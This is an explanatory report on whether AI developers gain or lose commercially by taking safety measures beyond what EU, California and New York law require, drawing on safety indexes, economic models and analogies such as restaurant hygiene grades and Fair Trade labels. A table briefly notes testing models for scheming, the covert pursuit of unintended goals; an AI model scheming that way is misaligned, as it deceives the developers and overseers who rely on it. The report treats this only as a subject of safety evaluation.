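# Whether AI firms gain or lose by doing more for safety than the law requires

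## What the law requires of AI developers and what counts as doing more

Companies that build advanced AI take many safety measures that no law requires. They test new models for dangerous abilities, keep some models from the general public, turn away some lawful business and publish accounts of misuse. Economists who study pollution control and workplace safety call this overcompliance, meaning that a firm does more than binding law requires of it in a given place at a given time. Whether AI firms gain or lose by it is disputed. Safeguards cost money and delay sales, and a rival that skips them may win customers. But buyers, employees, regulators and investors may prefer a more careful firm, and safeguards may save the firm the cost of an accident.

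Whether AI firms gain or lose by doing more for safety than the law requires depends on what the law requires. The rules that matter most here apply to developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They matter especially for frontier developers, which train the most capable of these models. Laws written for these companies are very new in Europe and the United States.

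### The rules as of December 2026

The European Union has the broadest rules. Under its AI Act of 2024, a developer's duties depend largely on how much computing went into training the model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the basic duties begin at about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Above that threshold, developers must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ operations, or when the EU's AI Office designates a smaller model as a systemic risk, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Act states these four duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able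 to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...".

California acted first in the United States, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they identify dangerous capabilities, what they do when they find them, whether they use outside assessors and how they protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a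 trained model). They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their own internal use of such models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

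These duties are mostly duties to disclose. SB 53 requires no particular test and gives no official the power to stop a release. Its threshold for harm is also very high, since a "catastrophic risk" must be a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident in its own right only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company that discloses a theft in which no one was hurt will usually be doing more than California requires.

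Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces the same penalty as one that publishes none. A firm that promises more than the statute demands is therefore legally bound to keep those promises, at least until it revises the framework. It may do so if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Penalizing broken promises makes them more believable, but it also gives cautious firms a reason to promise little.

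Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the text, which uses California's definitions and thresholds but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office, renew it every two years and share the office's running costs. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has approved a third law, S.B. 315, which goes further than either by requiring evaluation by an outside party, whereas California and New York only require developers to disclose how far they used one.

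The state laws may bind fewer companies than their publicity suggests. In May 2026, as CSIS reported, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It placed around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which is enough for Europe's top tier but not California's. Outsiders can only estimate how many operations a model's training used, so the true California list may be longer. If the count is roughly right, some of the best-known safety frameworks were still voluntary under California law.

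No comprehensive federal statute governs AI developers. When some members of Congress took up the subject with new urgency in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson called on the laboratories to regulate themselves. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he said, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump also remained opposed to regulation. Senate negotiators were then working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). After the November elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary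 for the libertarian Cato Institute, saw an appetite for regulation among the new members but noted that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

In the meantime, the federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 order invites companies to give the government early access to their models, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Laws on negligence, fraud and defective products apply to AI firms as they do to other companies.

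### Practices that go further

Most of what developers do beyond these rules falls into six kinds of practice. The cases in the table come from CSIS and from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

| Practice | What binding rules ask | A case that goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper tests before release | EU: an evaluation, in broad terms. California: a summary of whatever assessments the firm's own framework prescribes | Anthropic tests its models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developer did not intend |
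| Staged release | Nothing in California or New York | In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to vetted organisations |
| Misuse classifiers | Risk reduction by means the firm chooses | Anthropic runs separate filters that screen conversations for dangerous content |
| Limits on lawful uses | Nothing | Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract |
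| Outside review | California and New York: disclosure of how far the firm used it | Five developers let CAISI test models before release |
| Disclosure of incidents | Confidential reports of the gravest incidents | OpenAI regularly publishes accounts of malicious uses it has disrupted |

Five of the six cases involve Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and four of those involve no other company. This reflects both Anthropic's conduct and how much it publishes about it.

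The line between obeying the law and exceeding it is clearest for staged release. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because it could find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS pointed out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have decided differently. The line is much harder to draw for testing. A European developer must evaluate its most powerful models, but the EU AI Act does not settle how long the evaluation should take or which experts it should involve, so firms may disagree about whether a given test is required or extra.

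### Which developers do more

For the Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower policies. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew, using absolute standards and choosing their own weights. The institute averaged the grades on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The table shows the overall results and the results for three of the domains.

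| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
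| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

(The institute prints OpenAI's grade as C in its tables and C+ in its text. A C fits the way it rounds the other scores.)

The companies' scores vary widely, and even the highest are low. Anthropic led in five domains, and OpenAI led in risk assessment because it tested for more kinds of danger and used a wider range of outside testers. The reviewers also faulted Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" and for retreating from an earlier promise to pause development, and they found that OpenAI's management can overrule its safety advisory group.

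The index is an imperfect guide to overcompliance. It depends on what companies choose to publish, and the institute has to assume that official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence, which is more a policy position than a safety practice. The grades also don't separate legal compliance from voluntary effort. The institute attributes the ratings of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, largely to China's regulations. Mistral, a French company under the EU's rules, came last, although the institute stopped collecting evidence before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

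In 2023 and 2024 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments, not backed by any statute, from 16 companies on matters such as adversarial testing, sharing information about risks and the security of model weights. In an earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and awarded a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence.

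The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. The average for the security of model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A firm with excellent security would still score zero if it disclosed nothing, because the companies had promised the White House that they would protect their weights but not that they would describe the protection publicly. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this and blamed the design of the commitments, which made nobody responsible for checking them.

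The two exercises broadly agree. Both place OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta near the top, though their methods differ and their evidence dates are a year and a half apart. But both give credit for disclosure, so some of the agreement may arise because all four companies are in the habit of publishing.

### Why the minimum moves

Much of today's law began as voluntary practice. In the preamble to SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. New York's legislature made almost the same finding. The practice spread quickly before the law required it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, while most risk management remained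 voluntary.

Suppose that a large developer whose models exceed California's threshold published a framework in 2024 and changed nothing important afterwards. The company exceeded the legal minimum until the state's requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, and from then on it only met them. Whatever advantage it had gained from being unusual shrank, and its large rivals now had to bear a cost that it already bore. A firm can also go from exceeding the minimum to only meeting it by growing, because the heaviest duties begin when revenue passes $500 million.

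The legal minimum can also fall. New York's legislature first passed a much stronger RAISE Act. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the 2026 amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Earlier drafts would also have required outside evaluation and banned the release of high-risk models, but legislators removed both provisions, according to CSIS. A federal statute could lower the minimum further. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress overrode the states and imposed weaker duties, firms that only comply with California law today would exceed the minimum without changing what they do.

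Executive orders can change what the law requires faster than legislation can. Anthropic voluntarily restricted Mythos in April 2026. On 12 June, the federal government issued an export-control directive that barred people who are not US citizens from both Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model, which made part of Anthropic's voluntary restriction mandatory. Evidence about the rewards of voluntary safety therefore needs to be tied to a date and place, so that legal compliance is not counted as voluntary action.

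### What it means to gain or lose

A firm that does more than the law requires can gain or lose in sales, prices, and its ability to hire and keep skilled staff. Its legal treatment may change, for instance through lighter inspection or smaller penalties. Its cost of capital, the return investors demand before they lend to it or buy its shares, may also change, and tends to be lower for a company that looks less risky. The direct cost of the safeguards and the business the firm turns away or serves late reduce any gains.

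A company's gain from a safeguard can be measured against how it would have done without the safeguard or against how its rivals do. The safeguard may leave the company better off and still help its rivals more, for example if it calms public fear of AI in general while only that company pays for it. When a few laboratories compete, the comparison with rivals often matters more.

With so few firms, it is hard to tell whether safety work affects commercial success. Among nine companies, the correlation between safety grades and commercial success must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even before adjusting for other large differences between them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the top three in the index, also build some of the most capable models on sale, so if they sell more than Mistral, customers may just want a better model. The companies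 differ in price, home market and sales force size too. Commercial success may also lead to better safety grades, since a company with large revenues can afford a large safety team.

When Anthropic explained why it was holding back its Mythos model, it also told the world how powerful the model was. A bank that signed a contract with Anthropic the following month might have wanted a careful supplier, or the best tool for finding holes in its software, and the sales figures would look the same either way.

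Better evidence has to hold product quality fixed. An experiment can do this by offering buyers two products that differ only in their safeguards. Comparing results before and after one company changes its safeguards on a known date, while keeping the same model, comes close. In older industries such as chemicals, many plants work under the same rule and some go beyond it, so researchers have enough cases to compare, which they lack in AI.

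## When it pays a firm to exceed a legal minimum

A firm that is considering a safeguard no law requires can put these gains and losses into a single sum by comparing its yearly profit with the safeguard and without it. The change in yearly profit is

m × R × (a − d) + H + G + (p₀ − p₁) × L − C − T

where R is the firm's revenue and m its margin, the share of each extra dollar of sales that it keeps as profit. The safeguard attracts a fraction a of sales, or lets the firm raise prices to the same effect, and drives away a fraction d. H stands for savings on hiring and G for the value of milder treatment by regulators. The yearly chance of a serious accident falls from p₀ to p₁, and L is the loss that an accident would cause the firm itself. C is direct spending and T is the profit lost when testing delays sales. Exceeding the legal minimum pays when the total is above zero.

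### A worked example

In this example, all the figures are invented. A developer with revenue of $10 billion and a margin of 50% is considering a misuse classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests, that would cost $100 million a year. False alarms would reduce sales by 2%, and reassured customers would increase them by 1%. The classifier would lower the yearly chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%, and an accident would cost the firm $6.5 billion in lawsuits, lost contracts and repairs. The example leaves out hiring, regulation and delay at first.

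| Item | Working | Effect on yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| New customers | 1% × $10bn × 50% | +$50m |
| Lower accident risk | (3% − 1%) × $6.5bn | +$130m |
| Direct cost | | −$100m |
| Lost customers | 2% × $10bn × 50% | −$100m |
| Total | | −$20m |

The classifier loses the firm $20 million a year, so a manager who looks only at profit will reject it. The firm breaks even if an accident would cost it $7.5 billion, because cutting the risk by two percentage points is then worth $150 million a year. It also breaks even if the classifier attracts 1.4% of sales instead of 1%, or if the firm saves $20 million a year on recruitment. A delay would increase the loss, since losing one day's sales would reduce profit by about $14 million.

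The result depends heavily on the chance of an accident without the classifier, which nobody can measure well. The firm gains $45 million from using the classifier if that chance is 4% a year, but loses $85 million if it is 2%. Two managers who care only about profit could therefore make opposite decisions because they disagree about the odds of an accident that neither has experienced.

This calculation includes only the firm's own losses. Suppose the same accident would also do $20 billion of damage to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders, such as patients of a hospital that criminals attack with the help of the firm's model. The classifier would save those people $400 million a year on average, twenty times its net cost to the firm. But they don't pay the firm for preventing the harm, so the saving doesn't appear in its accounts. Economists call such an effect on outsiders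 an externality.

Courts can make the firm pay for part of that harm. If lawsuits made the developer pay 5% of the outsiders' losses, its own loss would rise by $1 billion to $7.5 billion, and the classifier would break even. The effect of liability is limited, because shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. A developer worth $2 billion would gain at most $40 million a year from the same reduction in risk, however large the disaster.

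### Do firms reason this way?

Case studies of industrial pollution suggest that firms do consider whether exceeding a legal minimum will pay. The Environmental Law Institute's *Beyond Compliance* (2001) collects papers from a workshop sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency. In one, Mark Sharfman of the University of Oklahoma described four projects in which the oil company Conoco or the chemicals company DuPont went further than environmental rules required. Conoco spent $560,000 on equipment that cut emissions from 16 natural gas wells to almost nothing. The company recovered product worth $60,000 a year and saved more than $2 million in compliance costs. DuPont put recycled plastic into its Tyvek envelope material because Federal Express and the US Postal Service wanted it, but not into the Tyvek it sold for house building and protective clothing, where customers did not ask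 for it.

Sharfman concluded that going beyond compliance had to make economic sense in all four cases. But all four projects went ahead, so they cannot show how many others the companies dropped because they expected to lose money, or how often firms go beyond compliance at a loss.

Some firms exceed the minimum without deciding to. In the same proceedings, Sushenjit Bandyopadhyay and John Horowitz, of the University of Maryland, reported that American factories and sewage plants typically release much less organic pollution than their permits allow. One Maryland sewage plant discharged about 8 milligrams per litre when its permit allowed between 20 and 30, depending on the season. Public utilities own most of these plants, so competition for customers cannot be the reason. The economists listed six possible explanations, including loose standards, pressure from local communities, falsified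 reports and the expectation of stricter rules.

Two of their other explanations carry over to AI. Pollution equipment may come in only a few sizes, so a plant must either break its limit or emit well below it. Equipment that a plant installs to meet a strict rule on one pollutant may also remove another. Similarly, a developer that sells the same model worldwide must evaluate its most powerful models for the European market, so when it sells them in an American state with no such rule, it exceeds the minimum there at no extra cost. Counting that as voluntary caution would overstate how much the firm gave up.

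### Buyers who cannot see safety

Whether a safeguard attracts customers depends first on whether they can tell that it works. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses a model of the used-car trade to show what can happen when they can't. The seller knows whether a car is good but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times that, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If the price is 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them. Average quality is still half the price, so no car sells at any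 price. If buyers could see quality, all the cars could be sold to people who value them more.

Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge by average quality, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. A careful AI developer has the same problem if the public judges AI as a whole, because it pays for the safeguard and all its rivals share in the better reputation.

Safety against rare disasters is a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. With the invented risks above, a developer without the classifier has a 74% chance of going ten years with no serious accident, and a developer with it has a 90% chance. Ten years without a serious accident are therefore weak evidence of which developer uses the classifier. Customers see the false alarms every week, so they notice the safeguard's drawbacks much sooner than its benefits, which tends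 to make d larger than a.

*Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises a 1981 model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, which shows how sellers can have a reason to keep up quality that buyers cannot inspect in advance. In the model, prices stay above cost, so a seller who cheats has future profits to lose. The longer customers take to find out, the further above cost prices need to be. Suppose good quality costs $1 more per unit, the interest rate is 10%, and a seller who cheats loses all its customers once they know. If they find out after a year, a profit of 10 cents per unit is enough to keep the seller honest. If they have only a 3% chance of finding out each year, the profit needs to be about $3.33 per unit.

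Competition can remove that profit. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, showed that when customers cannot see quality before they buy, price competition among firms can eliminate the premium that makes high quality worthwhile. Kranton argued that industry associations may then be needed to maintain quality by setting standards and punishing members that ignore them. Europe has a tradition of such associations, but in the United States generally only the government may regulate relations among firms, which would limit what an American industry body could enforce on AI developers. On this reasoning, a price war among AI laboratories would weaken the incentive for safety work that customers cannot see, even if customers cared about safety as much as before.

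A firm has more reason to exceed a legal minimum when it can prove its quality to buyers. Lecture notes from MIT describe a "full disclosure principle" that is roughly the inverse of Akerlof's lemons principle. If sellers can prove their quality cheaply, the best seller will do so. Buyers then assume that silent sellers have something to hide, so the next best discloses too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. This works in AI only if buyers believe the proof. A test by an outside body comes closer to credible proof than a developer's description of its own precautions, but no test can directly measure how rarely a disaster will happen.

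### Standing apart from rivals

A firm may exceed the legal minimum when customers can see the difference and some want more than the law guarantees. Seema Arora and Shubhashis Gangopadhyay built a model of this in 1995 to explain why companies cut pollution below legal limits. In the model, all buyers prefer cleaner products but differ in how much they will pay for them. One firm profits by selling a cleaner product to those who will pay most, and its rival sells a cheaper, dirtier one to the rest.

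Suppose 30 of 100 business customers would pay $20 a month more for an AI service with a certain safeguard, the other 70 would pay only $2 more, and the safeguard costs $5 a month per customer. Two firms that sell the same service without it will undercut each other until their profits nearly disappear. If one adds the safeguard and charges $15 more, it loses the 70 but keeps the 30, and earns $300 a month from them. The firm exceeds the minimum partly to escape price competition. This works only if customers know which firm has the safeguard. *Experimental study of Compliance and leverage* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) cites Arora and Gangopadhyay's work for the importance of public recognition to voluntary environmental programmes.

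A legal minimum affects even firms that already meet it. In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, Ronnen (1991) studied sellers who pay a fixed cost to develop quality and then compete on both quality and price. When the law forces low-quality sellers to improve, their products become more like those of high-quality sellers, and price competition increases. The high-quality sellers respond by raising their own quality further, although they already met the standard. The quality gap still ends up narrower than before, so buyers get better products and sellers compete harder on price.

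A tougher legal minimum can increase overcompliance. It may still hurt the careful firm, which spends more on quality and faces a competitor closer to it in quality. Ronnen found that a well-chosen standard makes society better off even when the product affects nobody outside the market, and that the case for a standard is stronger for safety products, which also protect people who did not buy them.

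The result depends on how firms compete. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Valletti (2000) showed that a mild minimum standard always lowers total welfare if firms first pay to develop quality and then choose how much to sell, with prices adjusting afterwards. AI developers compete on both price and quantity. They publish prices and cut them to win customers, but they also have to commit in advance to computing capacity, which limits how much they can sell. Neither result applies to them directly, and both assume that buyers can see quality.

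### Rules that cost rivals more

A firm that already exceeds the legal minimum has less to lose from a stricter law than its competitors do, and may gain from one. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained how a firm can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive. Unlike selling below cost to drive out a competitor, this strategy requires no period of losses, and it is profitable even if the competitor survives. They listed product standards and government regulation as possible tools, and noted that a mandatory standard may exclude competitors while costing the leading firm almost nothing.

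Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small firms that follow it. When a rule raises the small firms' costs, they sell less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. The rule is profitable for it if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. The increase in price is

ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ (ε_s × (1 − σ)))

where ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, ε and ε_s measure how strongly demand and the small firms' supply respond to price, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. If a rule adds $1 to rivals' costs, σ is one half, ε is 1 and ε_s is 2, the price rises by 50 cents. The leader then gains from any rule that raises its own average cost by less than 50 cents. If customers would simply stop buying at a higher price, it gains nothing.

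A firm may also have reason to lobby for a law requiring a safeguard it would not adopt alone. As a voluntary measure, the classifier costs the imaginary developer $20 million a year. If a law required every developer to use it, the 2% of customers who dislike false alarms could not avoid them by switching, and the 1% who want the safeguard would have no reason to switch. As long as customers kept buying AI, the firm would pay $100 million for the classifier and save $130 million in accident losses, a gain of $30 million. The law would also give it an advantage over smaller rivals, since $100 million is 1% of its revenue but 10% of the revenue of a rival with sales of $1 billion. California's revenue threshold reduces that advantage by sparing smaller developers the heaviest duties.

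Cason and Gangadharan mention the same motive in connection with pollution, where firms may comply to guide regulators towards higher industry-wide standards that raise their rivals' costs. The Cato Institute's *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, however, argued that theories of this kind were no more valid than older stories about predatory pricing, which economists had largely abandoned. The theory is also hard to test from what firms say, because a developer that sincerely wants safer AI and one that wants to burden its rivals would ask for the same law. A company may also use voluntary measures to head off a law or to show regulators that it can be trusted.

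### A supplier and its competing business customers

Most of these theories come from industries that sell finished products. AI developers also sell access to their models to other businesses, which build products on them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled how safety spending arises when one provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency is fined or loses reputation, while the provider faces no direct penalty.

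The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over its fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to do with its own data.
4. The agencies choose how much to sell.

An agency's cost per unit of output is a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β. Here n is the provider's safety training, k is the agency's own, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the agency's particular work. The fraction is the cost of avoidable accidents, which is scaled by b and shrinks as training increases, at a rate set by β. The constant a covers ordinary production costs and any accidents that training cannot prevent.

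Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, but the industry gains nothing when customers move between agencies. With five agencies whose services are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas give a combined level of safety training about 1.5 times the level that maximizes joint profit. But adding more competitors can reduce each agency's safety spending because it cuts the agency's profits.

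The provider has no accidents of its own to avoid, but it invests in safety because a safer model is worth more to the agencies, which lets it charge them a higher fee. It keeps only part of that extra value, because it bargains over the fee after it has spent the money. If the agencies pay by subscription and also do some training themselves, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the level that would be best for the whole industry, where φ is its bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1. If φ and ρ are both one half, it invests a quarter of that level. The agencies would collectively gain by paying it to do more, but because each bargains separately, none has a reason to pay for a benefit that all of them share.

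In the model, the provider invests more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the token, the small unit of text by which developers usually bill. It also invests more when it has more business customers, since one round of training serves them all. With enough customers, it may invest so much that they stop doing their own training. Tsoy argued that competition among several providers would lower their fees without much changing their safety investment, provided that customers find it costly to switch. If switching were free, price competition would leave the providers earning nothing from their customers.

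If a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to the agencies to cover the cost, and safety investment stays the same. New liability can raise investment if training can prevent most of the accidents it covers. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business less profitable and can reduce investment.

The model covers frequent, smaller errors, such as offensive language or unqualified advice, whose number falls predictably as training data grows. It leaves out catastrophic risk. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that does not embarrass it, but it has little reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same AI to plan an attack, because the victims are not its customers. Tsoy also assumed that additional safety training never makes an AI less useful, which rules out the lost sales that make the imaginary developer's classifier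 unprofitable. The result is therefore a best case for the view that business customers will pay developers to exceed the minimum, and even in that case the provider may do too little.

### How a weak minimum can lower safety

A developer's voluntary effort also depends on what the law requires of the companies around it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a game between a regulator, a "generalist" that creates a general-purpose model and a "specialist" that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to divide the revenue. The generalist builds the model to some level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. If either company refuses to take part, both earn nothing.

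In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, so customers pay for every improvement. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation and an equal split of revenue, each company adds 0.25. The product's safety reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

If the law requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, slightly less than the two firms would have achieved anyway, and they still split revenue equally, the generalist can do nothing and earn 0.245. The specialist must spend 0.2401 to reach 0.49, but its half of the revenue is also 0.245, so it makes a tiny profit and still takes part. Without the law, doing nothing would not have worked for the generalist, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25.

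Laufer and colleagues let the two companies split revenue in the way that maximizes their total profit. The generalist then takes about 88% of revenue and does half the work, the specialist makes no profit, and safety again ends at 0.49. The table compares this case with no regulation and with a stricter minimum on both companies.

| Legal minimum | Generalist's safety level | Final safety level | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
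|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.370 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the generalist, 1.0 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the stricter rules, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They could not have reached this outcome by agreement, because once the generalist had done its share, the specialist would have gained by doing less than it had promised, and the generalist would have known this in advance. The law makes the promise credible, which gives companies a reason other than harming competitors to ask for regulation.

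The drop in safety from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, and its size depends on the numbers chosen. But Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum on the specialist lowers safety whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. The danger comes from rules that bind only the businesses that adapt models and require slightly less than existing practice. California's law is not such a rule, because it binds developers of the models themselves.

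Tsoy found no such backfiring. The two models differ in how the downstream company responds when its provider does less. In Tsoy's model, business customers who do their own training already make up the whole shortfall, so a weak minimum gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the downstream company adds a fixed amount whatever it receives, until the law forces it to fill the gap. Which model is closer to reality depends on how easily businesses can correct the faults of the AI they use. A travel agency can teach a chatbot its cancellation policy, but it probably cannot do much about the chatbot's ability to find security holes in other people's software.

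Laufer and colleagues also simulated a version in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. When work on one made work on the other cheaper, and the law set a minimum for the generalist or for both companies, the companies exceeded the required level of safety. When the two kinds of work interfered with each other, investment generally fell, and in some cases one company specialised in safety and the other in performance.

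## Whether customers reward safer products

A safeguard attracts customers only if they notice it, believe it works and care enough to change what they buy. Researchers have measured how often this happens in markets much older than AI, and their results give a rough idea of how large the reward can be and what it depends on.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens out of 100 for years, but diners had no easy way to learn the scores. From 16 January 1998, every restaurant received a card at its next inspection, with an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

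In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie matched inspection results with confidential sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors arrived at random times, so some restaurants had a grade card months before others, and those still waiting served as a comparison group. They also compared each restaurant with itself over time, so a good location or a famous chef could not explain the results.

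Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Once restaurants had to display the cards, those with an A took in 5.7% more than before, those with a B gained only 0.7%, and those with a C lost 1%. The average restaurant had sales of about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth nearly $15,000 annually, about $13,000 more than a B.

Jin and Leslie estimated that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Some of that rise probably came from lenient inspectors, because a suspicious number of restaurants afterwards scored exactly 90, and an inspector may overlook a small violation in a kitchen that would otherwise score 89. But hospital admissions for food poisoning also fell by about 20%. Diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not account for the whole fall, so many kitchens must have become cleaner.

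Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule. Restaurants there received the same card but could choose whether to display it. An A raised revenue by only 3.3% in these cities, and restaurants with a B or a C did about as well as those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggested that news reports had led diners to think that display was compulsory everywhere. A diner who saw no card would assume that the inspector had not come yet, so a restaurant could safely hide a B. Under the "full disclosure principle", buyers infer that a seller who discloses nothing has a bad product. They can do this only if they know that the seller had something to disclose, and someone choosing a chatbot rarely knows which safety test results its developer could have published.

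In a later paper, *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie (2009) found that reputation gave chain restaurants a reason to stay clean, though franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's good name. The incentive also varied with how many repeat customers an area had. Official grade cards still improved hygiene significantly, and Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information.

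### Fair Trade coffee

Many AI safeguards, such as filters that refuse to help with an attack, mainly protect strangers, whereas a clean restaurant kitchen protects the customer who pays for the meal. The closest parallel among consumer products is the Fair Trade label, which certifies that farmers in poor countries received a guaranteed minimum price and that their farms used no forced or child labour. Coffee drinkers cannot taste whether these standards were met, so Fair Trade certification is a credence good, like safety against rare disasters.

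Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, ran two experiments in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. They used the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees that the stores sold loose from bins. The first experiment compared sales when the bins carried a Fair Trade label with sales when they carried a generic placebo label, since any new sign may catch a shopper's eye. With price and coffee unchanged, the Fair Trade label raised sales by almost 10%.

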